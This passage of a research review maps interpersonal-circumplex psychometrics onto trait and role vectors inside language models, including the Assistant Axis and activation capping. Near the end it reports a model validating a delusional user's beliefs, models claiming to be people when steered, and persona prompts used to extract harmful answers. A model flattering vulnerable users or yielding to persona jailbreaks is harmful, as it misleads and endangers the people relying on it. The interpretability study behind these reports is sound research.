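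| Interpersonal problems | 1,381 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.092 | 0.067 |
| Interpersonal goals | 318 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.131 | 0.077 |

All seven samples passed the rotation test, so none looks like a simple structure with traits only at the axes. They also passed the Fisher test for equal distance from the centre, but the checklist and the goals questionnaire failed the gap test for equal spacing. The last two columns come from versions of Browne's model that require equal distance from the centre. Letting the spacing vary improved the fit in every sample.

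Acton and Revelle concluded that every questionnaire had circumplex structure. Their results are strong evidence against independent axes, but an uneven circle describes most of the samples better than a perfect one. The gap and rotation tests used deviation scores, which remove any general factor, while Browne's model used the raw answers.

Not every questionnaire about social behaviour produces a circle. In *Structural Analysis of Social Behavior (SASB)*, Pincus, Gurtman and Ruiz (1998) gave a large group of adults several measures of the interpersonal circle and a related instrument based on a different theory. The measures of the interpersonal circle formed circles, but the related instrument formed an ellipse, both in this group and among psychiatric inpatients.

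### How much misfit to accept

Whether these circles pass Browne's test depends heavily on the limit for RMSEA. For a sample of N people and a model with df degrees of freedom, the formula is

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

In the sample of 716 people, the equally spaced model had a χ² of 479.91 with 24 degrees of freedom, which gives an RMSEA of √[455.91 / (24 × 715)] = 0.163. Allowing unequal spacing between the octants reduced χ² to 166.81 with 17 degrees of freedom and RMSEA to 0.111.

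Browne and Robert Cudeck suggested the usual limit of 0.08 in 1992. None of the seven samples meets it when the spacing is equal, as a perfect circle requires, and four meet it when the spacing is free. Under Locke's looser limit of 0.13, all seven samples pass with free spacing and three pass with equal spacing, so whether a perfect circle fits any of the samples depends on the limit.

There are reasonable arguments against applying the 0.08 cutoff for RMSEA strictly. Measurement noise weakens all the correlations, which also shrinks the model's errors, so a poor questionnaire can have a better RMSEA than a good one. In Acton and Revelle's data, the goals scales had very low internal consistencies (0.24 to 0.64) and a free-spacing RMSEA of 0.077. In the larger sample, Wiggins's original scales had internal consistencies of 0.78 to 0.92 but an RMSEA of 0.111, even though they did better on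 the gap test. RMSEA also depends on how researchers estimate the model. In Study 2, Gaines and colleagues used another estimation method and rejected the ideal model, whose typical error in predicting the correlations was 0.31. The formula gives an RMSEA of about 0.06 for that model, which looks like a good fit.

Although these problems make 0.08 a poor limit for RMSEA, they do not justify a limit of 0.13. Researchers can also lower RMSEA by adding parameters. In a Norwegian study of 729 adults, about half of them patients, it fell from 0.114 to 0.078 only after the researchers let the model fit ten further correlations separately (Israel and Langeveld, 2021, *Psychometric properties of the Inventory of Interpersonal Problems (IIP-C)*). The estimated angles and the size of the errors in the correlations are more useful than RMSEA for judging a circle, because they show which traits are out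 of place and by how much.

Israel and Langeveld's own sample of 62 adolescents in Norwegian mental health clinics was too small to settle much. They tested a model with two perfectly circular factors and a general factor, and found an RMSEA of 0.131, with a confidence interval from 0.079 (an acceptable fit) to 0.182 (a very bad one). They found some encouragement in another measure of misfit, the standardised root mean square residual, which was 0.281. But they compared it with a limit of 0.80, apparently a slip for the usual 0.08, so this result counts against the model.

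### Interpersonal problems

The adolescents had answered the Inventory of Interpersonal Problems, whose items came from the complaints of 28 people seeking psychotherapy. Some items describe things that are hard to do, such as trusting others, and others describe things a person does too much, such as fighting. In *Construction of Circumplex Scales for the Inventory of Interpersonal Problems*, Alden, Wiggins and Pincus (1990) built the circular version from the original 127 items, using two samples of undergraduates. They removed a general factor of distress from the answers before looking for the circle.

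The general factor can hide the circle almost completely. Being too domineering and being too unassertive are opposites on the circle, but they had a raw correlation of 0.12 among the adolescents Israel and Langeveld studied. After the researchers adjusted for each person's overall level of problems, the correlation was −0.62.

In the study by Weide and colleagues, 822 people aged 16 to 89 answered the same inventory in German. All eight scales loaded substantially on the general factor. When the researchers let Browne's model place the scales freely, with the overly nurturant scale fixed at 0°, the order was correct but several scales were far from their expected angles. Domineering, for example, was at 137° instead of 90°.

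Part of that difference comes from the choice of starting point, which doesn't affect the model's fit. Rotating the circle 26° clockwise brings the average error to about zero and makes the comparison fairer.

| Scale | Expected | Estimated | After turning 26° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly nurturant | 0° | 0° | 334° |
| Intrusive | 45° | 63° | 37° |
| Domineering | 90° | 137° | 111° |
| Vindictive | 135° | 176° | 150° |
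| Cold | 180° | 208° | 182° |
| Socially avoidant | 225° | 244° | 218° |
| Nonassertive | 270° | 303° | 277° |
| Exploitable | 315° | 335° | 309° |

The typical error falls from 29° to 14°, and five of the eight scales are within 8° of their expected positions. The main remaining problem is that domineering and overly nurturant are much too far apart. On the ideal circle they would be 90° apart and therefore independent, but here they are 137° apart. The cosine of that angle is −0.73, so they are nearly opposites once the general factor is removed. If the failings of a language model had the same pattern, making it less domineering would also make it help users too much, a side effect that the ideal circle does not predict. The gap test is not sensitive enough to detect this kind of problem. The angles in the table score about 0.08 on it, well within Acton and Revelle's limit for eight scales.

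Weide and colleagues also used a Bayesian model, which starts with an expected value for each loading and adjusts it to the data. They took the expected values from a perfect circle and let each loading vary around its value with a standard deviation of 0.1. The final loadings had a congruence of 0.98 with the ideal ones on both circular factors, where 1 means the same pattern. But an exploratory factor analysis, which they only rotated as close as possible to the same ideal, had congruences of 0.80 for dominance and 0.74 for warmth.

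They regarded the higher figures as an advantage of the Bayesian method, but a model that assumes a circle at the start is likely to produce a result close to one. Congruence was still nearly 0.98 when the expectations were relaxed to a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the data do not strongly contradict a circle. The Bayesian loadings still put domineering and overly nurturant about 119° apart, so the largest irregularity in Browne's model appears here too.

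A second questionnaire gives more independent support. *Development and Validation of the Circumplex Scales of Interpersonal Problems* (Boudreaux, Ozer and colleagues, 2018) started with a list of 400 personal problems, many of which came from people's own descriptions. The list was not originally meant for a circular test. Judges identified 156 as interpersonal, and the researchers removed 18 that were vague or repetitive. They then chose 64 of the remaining 138 to represent the octants, partly by dropping items that the two main dimensions explained badly.

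In a new sample of over 700 students, the raw correlations among the eight scales were all positive, from 0.13 to 0.78. After the researchers adjusted for each person's average, the correlations ranged from −0.59 to 0.47 and followed the circular order. Two dimensions explained 63% of the variance in the adjusted scores. In both this sample and the one used to build the scales, the best model was again a circle, with the scales equally far from the centre but unevenly spaced around it.

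The new scales differed in angle from the matching scales of the older problem inventory by 6.6° on average, so two separately written sets of problems produced nearly the same circle. Both sets differed more from Wiggins's trait adjectives, the new scales by 25° on average and the older ones by 20°. People who describe themselves as warm are not necessarily too nurturing. A failing such as sycophancy could therefore be misplaced on the trait circle. If its assumed position of 315° were wrong by up to 25° either way, the predicted effect of a unit of extra warmth could be anything from 0.34 to 0.94, instead of 0.71.

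General factors also appear in questionnaires that aren't about problems. *Distinguishing Interpersonal Problems, Sensitivities, Values, and Efficacies* describes measures of the interpersonal circle as a group as having the same structure, a general level plus dominance and warmth. The meaning of the general factor is less clear. In Weide and colleagues' study, it had a loading of about 0.6 for neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions, which supports interpreting it as distress. Boudreaux and colleagues note that in other questionnaires it might reflect rigidity or a habit of choosing high or low answers.

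### Other languages and the pull of desirability

Most of these studies took place at universities in the United States and Canada, which limits what they can show about people in general. The German and Norwegian studies found the usual order in the interpersonal problems inventory, but they used translations of it, so they did not find the circle independently in another language.

In *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex of Personality Adjectives*, Saucier, Ostendorf and Peabody (2001) selected personality words separately in English and German and controlled for how good or bad each word sounds. They found two factors that were similar across the languages. One ran from assertive to unassertive, much like the dominance axis, but the other ran from "tight" to "loose", which is not the same as warmth. Yik and Russell report that this circle and Wiggins's overlapped only on the dominance axis.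 Dominance may therefore be easier than warmth to separate from general approval of a person. Some of the distance between "warm" and "cold" in a questionnaire may arise because almost everyone regards warmth as better.

### Agreeing with the nearest item

Factor analysis normally assumes that people with more of a trait give higher ratings to items about it. *Examining the Process of Responding to Circumplex Scales of Interpersonal Values Items* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) tested a different assumption, that people agree most with the items closest to their own position, or ideal point. Someone who wants to be extremely submissive would then find a moderately submissive statement too mild, and agree with it less than someone who wants to be moderately submissive.

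They analysed answers from 1,893 students at the University of Idaho to 64 items about what people value in their dealings with others. For 61 of the items, the estimated agreement rose to a peak and then fell. The fall was modest for 43 of these and strong for the other 18, including all eight items about submissiveness. The ideal-point model fitted the answers better than a standard model and ranked the highest scorers differently. But it was no better at predicting the students' traits and motives on other tests, so using it brought little practical gain.

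A simplified version shows what this way of answering would do to a factor analysis. Let a person's warmth w and dominance d be independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose an item's ideal point is at angle θ and distance ρ from the centre, and agreement falls with the squared distance between the person and that point:

agreement = −(w − ρ cos θ)² − (d − ρ sin θ)²

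= 2ρ(w cos θ + d sin θ) − (w² + d²) − ρ²

The first term of the second line is an ordinary item on the circle. The second term, w² + d², is the same for every item, so a factor analysis would find a general factor. People near the middle of the circle would tend to agree with everything a little more than people far from it, whether or not they were distressed. The ratio of the general factor's variance to the circle's is 1/ρ², which is 1 if the ideal points are one standard deviation from the centre and 0.11 if they are three. Most of Ling and colleagues' items had ideal points between two and four standard deviations from the centre. Real agreement does not follow an exact parabola, but at those distances the effect would be too small to explain the large general factor in questionnaires about problems.

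Ideal-point answers could also create part of a circle from a single trait. If people differ only in their dominance, d, their agreement with an item depends on d and d², which are uncorrelated, so a factor analysis finds two dimensions. Items with different ideal points then spread out along half a circle. Filling the other half would require items that very dominant and very submissive people both agreed with more than anyone in between. A half circle has room for only one pair of opposites with a strong negative correlation, and Wiggins's adjectives have four.

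## Studies linking the circle to wider models of personality

The interpersonal circle describes only part of a person's character. It covers traits such as bossiness and shyness, but not untidiness, imagination or a tendency to worry. Psychologists usually cover these with the Big Five, or five-factor model: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) and openness, which some researchers call intellect. A rival model, HEXACO, adds a sixth factor, honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness and modesty. It also defines some of the other five differently.

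### The plane of extraversion and agreeableness

In *The structure of interpersonal traits*, McCrae and Costa (1989) compared Wiggins's adjectives with a Big Five questionnaire. The 315 adults in the study described themselves on both, and peers and spouses also rated them on the Big Five. McCrae and Costa concluded that extraversion and agreeableness define the interpersonal circle, and that its circular order does not come from response habits or from people's assumptions about which traits go together.

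Estimates of the rotation between the two pairs of axes differ. Yik and Russell's average of 23.5° clockwise puts extraversion at 66.5° and agreeableness at 336.5°. Markey and Markey give a range of 45° to 60°, and a 60° rotation would put extraversion at 30° and agreeableness at 300°. Both estimates place extraversion in the gregarious-extraverted octant and agreeableness in the unassuming-ingenuous one. But moving one unit along the extraversion axis would add 0.40 units of warmth if the axis is at 66.5° and 0.87 if it is at 30°.

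The difference may depend on which parts of each trait a questionnaire emphasises. *Unifying the aspects of the big five, the interpersonal circumplex* (2013) splits extraversion into assertiveness and enthusiasm, and agreeableness into compassion and politeness. In three samples totalling 1,172 people, the four parts matched octants of the circle. In *Mapping the interpersonal domain* (2015), Barford, Zhao and Smillie found that assertiveness lined up with dominance and compassion with warmth, which leaves enthusiasm near 45° and politeness near 315°. An extraversion scale with many items about assertiveness would therefore lie closer to dominance than one with many items about enthusiasm.

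The other factors lie mostly outside this plane. Saucier and colleagues analyzed data from 164 students who rated themselves on Wiggins's adjectives and answered a questionnaire about 20 psychological needs. The eight octant scores together correlated at 0.73 with the need for dominance and 0.68 with the need for affiliation, but at only 0.28 with both impulsivity and the need for order. Eight unrelated predictors would produce a correlation of about 0.22 by chance in a sample of this size, so the circle contained almost no information about how impulsive or orderly the students were.

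Barford and colleagues found that honesty-humility pointed in the same direction on the circle as politeness. Their measure compares only directions, so most of the trait could lie outside the plane. People high in honesty-humility are reluctant to flatter others for gain, yet the trait points toward 315°, the position this reference earlier assumed for sycophancy. If both positions are right, the circle can't be used to distinguish sincere politeness from flattery.

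Some evidence also suggests that all of the Big Five traits affect how people are seen on the circle. In *Interpersonal perceptions of the five-factor model of personality* (2004), 462 participants read a description of a fictional person who was extremely high or low on one of these traits, then rated that person on Wiggins's adjectives. The ratings followed a cosine curve for every trait, including conscientiousness and openness. This shows what readers infer from a description, not that the traits occur together in real people.

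### One circle for each pair of factors

Hofstee and colleagues built their ten circles, one for each pair of Big Five factors, from 636 ratings in which college students described themselves or people they knew on 540 adjectives. For each adjective, they kept only the two largest loadings. They counted an adjective as a pure example of one factor if its largest loading was at least 3.73 times the second, which puts it within 15° of that factor's axis. "Domineering", for example, loaded at 0.43 on extraversion and −0.29 on agreeableness, so they treated it as a blend.

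They could place 496 of the adjectives, and only 67 of these were pure, which is strong evidence against simple structure. However, only 17 adjectives had loadings of 0.20 or more on three factors. Two factors are therefore enough to describe most trait words, although the pair differs from word to word.

Their table of adjectives gives a rough idea of how much the interpersonal circle covers. Extraversion, agreeableness and their blends account for 102 of the 496 adjectives, or about 21%. The rest depend on at least one other factor. A model of character that leaves out four-fifths of these adjectives is incomplete, although the number of words for a quality is an imperfect guide to its importance.

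Using only one circle can also misplace traits. Wiggins and a colleague had assigned "self-confident" and "self-assured" to the interpersonal circle because their highest loadings were on its dominance factor. Hofstee and colleagues point out that both words also loaded heavily on emotional stability (0.42 and 0.45, compared with 0.53 and 0.48 on the dominance factor). The words therefore point about 40° out of the circle's plane, and a dominance scale that includes them partly measures emotional stability.

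*Toward a periodic table of personality* uses the ten circles to compare questionnaires, placing 273 scales from ten popular personality inventories on them. But the ten circles predict less than a single circle does, because a trait's angle on one of them doesn't determine how it relates to every other trait. An equal blend of extraversion and agreeableness has a cosine of 0.5 with an equal blend of agreeableness and conscientiousness, since they share only agreeableness. To predict such relations, a developer would need each trait's loadings on all five factors.

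Trait words are also spread unevenly around the circles. Of the 79 words that blend agreeableness and emotional stability, 65 combine the desirable ends of both, as "patient" does, or the undesirable ends of both, as "irritable" does. For extraversion and agreeableness, the count is 38 of 68. Hofstee and colleagues warn that scales made from such words will correlate even if the underlying factors are independent.

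### One circle for the whole of personality

Among the Big Five scales, agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability tend to correlate with one another, as do extraversion and openness. Many psychologists describe these two groups as broader traits, or metatraits, called stability and plasticity. Włodzimierz Strus and colleagues developed the Circumplex of Personality Metatraits, which uses the two metatraits as perpendicular axes of a single circle for the whole of personality. Its angles have different meanings from those of the interpersonal circle.

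| Angle | Metatrait | Mixture of Big Five traits | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Plasticity | extraverted, open, emotionally stable | Passiveness |
| 45° | Integration | the desirable end of all five | Disharmony |
| 90° | Stability | agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable | Disinhibition |
| 135° | Self-restraint | agreeable, conscientious, introverted, less open | Sensation-seeking |

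*Anankastia or Psychoticism* tests this circle with a 72-item questionnaire in samples of 242 and 355 adults, mostly from central Poland. The strictest version of Browne's model had an RMSEA of 0.089 in the first sample and 0.097 in the second. Both values exceed the usual limit of 0.08 but are within the looser limit of 0.13 that the study adopted. The best result for an equally spaced circle in Acton and Revelle's comparison of interpersonal questionnaires was similar, at 0.092.

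But this is a test of eight scales that the model's developers designed to measure eight positions on a circle, so it can't show that two dimensions are enough to describe all of personality. Suppose the Big Five traits within each metatrait correlate at 0.3 and all the other correlations are 0. The best two dimensions then account for (1.6 + 1.3)/5, or 58%, of the variation in the five scores. Even if all five traits were independent, two dimensions would account for 40%.

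The study also reports that every Big Five trait could be located on the circle, but its criterion was lenient. A trait qualified if its correlations with the eight metatraits followed a cosine curve with an amplitude above 0.15, and a correlation of 0.15 explains only about 2% of the variance. The developers have also moved neuroticism from the opposite of stability to the opposite of integration, which changed its predicted correlation with plasticity from 0 to −0.71.

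Critics have questioned whether the metatraits exist. The psychologist John Digman derived two of them from 14 data sets in 1997. *Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five Model of Personality* reanalyses the same data and finds improper solutions, poor fit or both in almost every set. *Higher-order factors of personality* shows that blended items could produce the correlations between Big Five scales without any broader traits. Replication Index's *When personality psychologists are high* (2019) argues that psychologists overlooked a simpler explanation, the raters' response tendencies.

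DeYoung, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Are the metatraits fact or artifact?*, tested these explanations together. They standardised each person's answers to control for a habit of agreeing, used several raters per person to control for individual biases, and let items load on more than one factor to allow for blends. The Big Five were still correlated in both American and Croatian samples, and the correlations formed the two usual metatraits. This answers the critics well, but it supports the two axes and not the circle, because two independent metatraits with no traits between them would give the same result.

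### Separating description from approval

The tendency of desirable traits to go together can also hide a circle. "Cautious" and "timid" describe similar behaviour, but the first is a compliment and the second a criticism. "Bold" and "rash" differ in the same way at the other end of the scale. Psychologists use the term "evaluative factor" for the dimension from desirable to undesirable traits, whatever behaviour they describe.

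A simple model shows what it does to correlations. Let θ be the angle between what two words describe, and let p be the share of each word's variance that comes from approval. Let s be 1 if both words are compliments or both are criticisms, and −1 otherwise. Without measurement error, the correlation is

(1 − p) cos θ + p s

| Pair | Description only (p = 0) | Half approval (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
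| cautious and timid | 1 | 0 |
| cautious and bold | −1 | 0 |
| cautious and rash | −1 | −1 |

In the right-hand column, the four words look like two independent traits, cautious–rash and bold–timid, although they describe only one dimension of behaviour. Saucier and colleagues note that ordinary personality scales would also measure them as two independent traits. Deviation scoring doesn't solve the problem. The evaluative factor raises some correlations and lowers others, so it largely cancels out of each person's average when a questionnaire has equal numbers of flattering and unflattering words.

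Saucier and colleagues used data in which American students rated themselves and people they liked on 435 adjectives, and German adults and their acquaintances made the same kind of ratings on 430 German adjectives. Before rotation, the first factor in each set of ratings was almost purely evaluative. Its loadings correlated at 0.93 to 0.97 with how desirable separate judges considered the words.

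To remove the effect of approval, the researchers used the judges' scores to predict each person's ratings, then analysed only what the scores could not predict. This left two stable factors in each language. In the American data, they were the assertive–unassertive and tight–loose factors mentioned earlier. "Tight" people are orderly, thrifty and stern, and "loose" people are playful, emotional and disorganised. The German factors lay in the same plane as the American ones but were rotated by about 45°, so both languages had the same circle with different axes.

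The researchers then wrote scales for the eight octants of this circle, balancing compliments and criticisms in each. The "loose" scale, for example, includes both "affectionate" and "disorganized". Browne's model with equal spacing had an RMSEA of 0.053 in the American ratings they had used to choose the words. In a separate sample of 187 students it was 0.096, a more realistic figure because the researchers hadn't used those answers to choose the words. Wiggins's revised adjectives scored 0.117 in the same sample, even though he had used these students' answers to build his original scales.

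The new circle and the interpersonal circle share only the dominance axis, but their other axes are related. When the researchers analysed both sets of scales together, the warm–cold and tight–loose factors correlated at 0.49, an angle of about 61°, and both were nearly independent of dominance. The two circles therefore cross along the dominance axis. If the remaining dimension is approval, removing it shortens the warm–cold axis to about half its length.

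The change of axis also affects what the circle can predict. The circle found after controlling for approval correlated 0.65 with impulsivity, compared with 0.28 for Wiggins's circle, but only 0.46 with the need for affiliation, compared with 0.68. It contains more self-control and less friendliness than Wiggins's circle.

Some of the circular pattern follows from the method. Suppose three independent traits are equally desirable, so that desirability lies in the direction (1, 1, 1). Removing it from the first trait, (1, 0, 0), leaves (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Any two remainders have a cosine of −0.5, so the three are 120° apart in a plane. Saucier and colleagues found angles very close to this, 114° to 124°, between extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. The even spacing of these three traits is therefore no evidence of a circle. Better evidence comes from the many adjectives that lie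 between them and from the similar results in English and German.

It is also debatable whether approval should be removed. Among 361 Germans, self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings correlated at an average of 0.56 on the non-evaluative scales, 0.52 on Big Five scales and 0.44 on scales made from the most evaluative words. This suggests people agree more about what someone is like than about how good they are. But Saucier and colleagues accept that desirability is a useful predictor and that removing it discards real information. Wiggins had argued that interpersonal traits with no differences in desirability would be "a feeble representation of real-life categories of social perception".

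The same problem could arise in any system that learns about traits from human descriptions, including language models, because people often describe and judge one another at the same time. If a model learns the two together, approval could be its strongest trait dimension. "Warm" would then resemble "reliable" and "intelligent", while "cautious" and "bold" might look unrelated. Comparing the raw trait vectors could hide a real circle, but removing approval could make independent virtues look opposed. Calculating the angles with and without approval, using desirability scores from separate judges, would expose either mistake.

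## Measurements of trait and role vectors inside models

Lu and colleagues made vectors for hundreds of roles and traits, and the strongest pattern in them looks partly like approval. Their work and several similar studies also show how many dimensions a model's characters occupy, though none of the researchers set out to test the interpersonal circle.

### 275 roles and 240 traits

Lu and colleagues studied three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from another model, they listed 275 roles and wrote five instructions for each. They combined every instruction with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. One question was how the model views people who take credit for others' work. A judging model sorted the answers into full performances of the role, partial ones in which the tested model still called itself an AI, and failures.

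The researchers made the role vectors by averaging a middle layer's activations over the answers, with separate averages for full and partial performances. They dropped any group with fewer than ten answers, which left 377 to 463 vectors per model. They then subtracted the average vector from each and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on.

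For each of 240 traits, they instead subtracted answers showing the opposite of the trait from answers showing the trait. The table gives the number of components that together account for 70% of the variation.

| | Gemma | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Traits | 4 | 4 | 7 |

If the 240 trait vectors were unrelated and equally long, it would take about 168 components to account for 70% of the variation. Far fewer are needed, so the traits are far from independent, although some of the overlap is trivial because the list includes near-synonyms such as "flippant" and "irreverent". A perfect circle would need only two components. Where four are needed to reach 70%, the largest two must account for at least half of that, or 35% of the variation, but less than the full 70%. For Llama's traits, the minimum is 20%. These figures are evidence against a single circle for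 all of a model's character. They provide little evidence about the interpersonal circle, which doesn't cover traits such as "methodical" or "poetic".

The components themselves are more informative. These are some of the traits at the two ends of each one:

| Component | Gemma | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | calm, methodical / edgy, mercurial | calm, serious / edgy, irreverent | diplomatic, supportive / petty, bitter |
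| 2 | efficient, concise / charismatic, curious | literal, grounded / philosophical, artistic | reserved, detached / dramatic, poetic |
| 3 | accommodating, empathetic, gregarious / dominant, arrogant | benevolent, forgiving, gregarious / cynical, callous, erudite | casual, empathetic, forgiving / technical, bombastic, erudite |

Gemma's third component looks the most like part of the interpersonal circle, but "gregarious" doesn't fit. The component runs from "accommodating", which belongs near 315° on the circle, to "arrogant", which belongs at 135°, so it could be a diameter. "Gregarious" belongs at 45°, at a right angle to that diameter, and should score about zero, but it is one of the five traits closest to the accommodating end. Qwen's third component runs from warm to cold, but it also runs from approachable to scholarly, a contrast the circle doesn't include.

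These vectors can't show whether opposite traits lie across from each other on a circle, because Lu and colleagues computed each trait's vector by subtracting its opposite. That subtraction would make the vectors for "introverted" and "extraverted" close to mirror images in any model.

### The Assistant Axis

The first component for roles, which runs from fantastical characters to evaluators and consultants, was similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between the roles' positions on it. The models' default character was almost at the consultants' end, only 3% of the way from the edge of the range. On the next nine components, it was between 27% and 50% of the way from the nearer edge. Lu and colleagues therefore defined a direction they called the Assistant Axis:

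Assistant Axis = (mean activation of the default assistant) − (mean of the role vectors)

At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in every model.

The first component for traits also separated what developers want from an assistant from what they discourage. It resembles the evaluative factor more than a diameter of a circle, whose two ends should describe opposite behaviour. "Calm", "methodical" and "supportive" describe quite different behaviour, and are alike mainly in that users would welcome them. Saucier and colleagues found a similar first factor in ratings of people, but they used judges' desirability scores to confirm that it was evaluative, whereas the comparison for models is based on reading lists of traits.

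The axis seems closer to a measure of suitability for an assistant's job than of general approval. Angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant, and "whimsical" is at the discouraged end in Gemma even though few people would call it a fault. The axis may instead reflect the metatrait of stability, which would also put "calm" and "diplomatic" together.

Some of this structure exists before a model learns to be an assistant. Lu and colleagues ran the finished Gemma model's answers through an earlier version that had only learned to predict text. The first component of the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the first component from the finished model. This shows that the earlier version distinguished the roles in much the same way, but it doesn't show that it would play them in the same way, because it only read the answers.

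The researchers also steered two such early models along the axis while they completed sentences like "I would describe myself as". Steering toward the assistant end produced more agreeable descriptions, such as "friendly" and "kind". It also made Gemma's descriptions less extraverted and less neurotic, and Llama's less open. A developer who used this axis to control warmth would therefore also change other traits, which would differ between models.

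Pushing the finished models away from the assistant end of the axis made them more likely to claim to be a person or another character, and strong pushes often produced mystical prose. Long conversations could also move a model along the axis without steering. Coding and writing tasks kept it near the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and discussions of the model's own nature moved it away. In one such conversation, Qwen told a user with growing delusions about the model's mind that the user was "touching the edges of something real".

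Lu and colleagues reduced such behaviour with a method called activation capping. If h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the lowest position allowed, the rule is

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Capping leaves the activation unchanged while it is above τ and otherwise raises it to τ. On prompts that used a persona to obtain harmful answers, capping several layers at once cut harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, without reducing overall performance on four tests of ability. In the conversation with the delusional user, the capped model became more measured. So a single direction can influence how readily a model validates its user, even if that direction is neither warmth nor dominance.

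### What roles share with the assistant

A strong common axis would make sense if every role were a modified version of the assistant. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found evidence for this in Gemma 3 4B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into a few directions, called features, from a list of about 65,000. They compared the default assistant with four roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories the model wrote.

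Removing unreliable features and those equally common in every setting left 108 features at an early layer, 225 at a middle layer and 196 at a late one. The assistant and all four roles shared 24 of the early features, 20 of the middle ones and 9 of the late ones. The roles therefore grew more distinct in later layers. One shared feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for each role. Story characters mostly lacked the features associated with the assistant.

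Vectors for different roles may therefore overlap because the model keeps some of the assistant's character in each role, rather than because the roles have similar manners. Four roles are too few to reveal a circular order, and Danilov and colleagues did not look for one.

A model's traits could form a circle even if the model builds its characters from separate features. Suppose there are eight perpendicular features, numbered around a ring, and each of eight traits uses four neighbouring features equally. The first trait uses features 1 to 4, the second uses 2 to 5, and so on. The cosine similarity between two traits then depends only on how many features they share.

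| Angle between traits | Features shared | Cosine | Cosine after subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 90° | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 135° | 1 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The last column matches Wiggins's straight-line version of the ideal circle, and two dimensions account for about 85% of the variation, but no feature in this example represents warmth or dominance. So a list of separate features is evidence for independent traits only if the researcher also checks how the traits share those features.

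### Personas on a curved surface

In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) questioned whether the straight-line distance between two characters shows how different they are. They collected about 2,000 personas. Of these, 500 were literary characters, and most of the others came from a public set of invented people. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 40 questions as each persona. For each answer, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token and subtracted the activation without a persona. They averaged these differences to get one point per persona.

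Two statistical methods estimate that neighbouring personas vary in 15 to 23 dimensions, depending on the model, layer and method, which is far more than two. These estimates count local directions of variation, whereas Lu and colleagues' 4 to 19 components are the directions needed to explain 70% of the variance.

Xu and colleagues then measured distance in three steps. They linked each persona to its nearest neighbours and calculated the length of each link with a rule that stretches unusual directions:

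length² = sum over local directions of (displacement² / local variance)

If nearby personas have a variance of 4 in one direction and 1 in another, a displacement of 2 counts as a distance of 1 in the first direction and 2 in the second. The distance between two distant personas is the length of the shortest route through the links, which can bend around regions with no personas.

To test these distances, they asked the models 150 questions about how each persona would behave. They then formed 10,000 groups of three, each with a reference persona, one that behaved similarly and one that behaved very differently. A distance measure was right for a group if it placed the similar persona closer to the reference, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

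| Distance measure | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Straight line with stretching | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Route through neighbours | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Route through neighbours with stretching | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The full method improved on straight lines by 5.1 to 6.1 percentage points, but not all of the gain came from curvature. Stretching alone, which also works in a flat space, added 2.2 to 2.4 points. The route alone added 3.5 to 3.7 points in the main comparison, but when Xu and colleagues kept the route and removed the stretching in a separate check, the scores were only 1.2 to 1.7 points above those for straight lines. Curvature seems to help, but its share of the gain is uncertain. Even the best measure was wrong about a third of the time, although in behaviour the "different" persona was always at least three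 times as far from the reference as the similar one.

The curved routes were more useful for blending two personas. The usual method mixes their vectors along a straight line, while Xu and colleagues followed a smoothed version of the route. In one example, they moved from a soft-spoken paediatrician who avoids conflict to a combative trial lawyer, and asked how each would respond to public criticism from a colleague. Halfway along the straight line, the model both welcomed and strongly rejected the criticism, whereas at the same point on the curved route it calmly accepted the valid points and asked for a later meeting to present its evidence.

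Coherence here means how similar a persona's replies were to one another over 20 turns of dialogue. For the 50 pairs whose curved and straight routes differed most, coherence was 0.72 at both ends. At the midpoint it fell to 0.43 on the straight route and 0.66 on the curved one. In Llama, Big Five scores moved in the intended direction in 69% of steps along the curved route and 52% along the straight one. Human raters gave the curved route 3.82 out of 5 for naturalness and the straight route 3.41. When the two routes nearly coincided, the ratings were almost the same, at 3.72 and 3.65.

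None of this is evidence for a circle of traits. A circumplex places traits around a ring, while people or personas can lie anywhere inside it. In the Personality Project's simulation, for example, the traits form a perfect circle, but the simulated people form a flat, round cloud that is densest in the middle. Conversely, personas could lie on a surface shaped like a saddle or a rolled-up sheet even if their traits had no circular order.

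The descriptions of the paediatrician and the lawyer put them near 315° and 135°, on opposite sides of the interpersonal circle. A route around the edge would pass through either an outgoing persona at 45° or a withdrawn one at 225°. Xu and colleagues instead obtained a moderate professional at the midpoint, who seems to belong nearer the centre.

Xu and colleagues used the interpersonal circle only as one of six sources of test questions, drawing 30 of the 180 candidates from it. One question is about how to lead a project with someone who has a different working style. They used the answers to measure how similarly two personas behaved, and did not check whether the answers followed a circular order.

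### Why Big Five vectors leave the question open

Many researchers make vectors for only the Big Five traits, and these often look independent. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found an average cosine similarity between trait vectors of about 0.09 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.08 in Gemma 3 27B, or angles of about 85°. The pattern of angles was similar in the two other models they tested.

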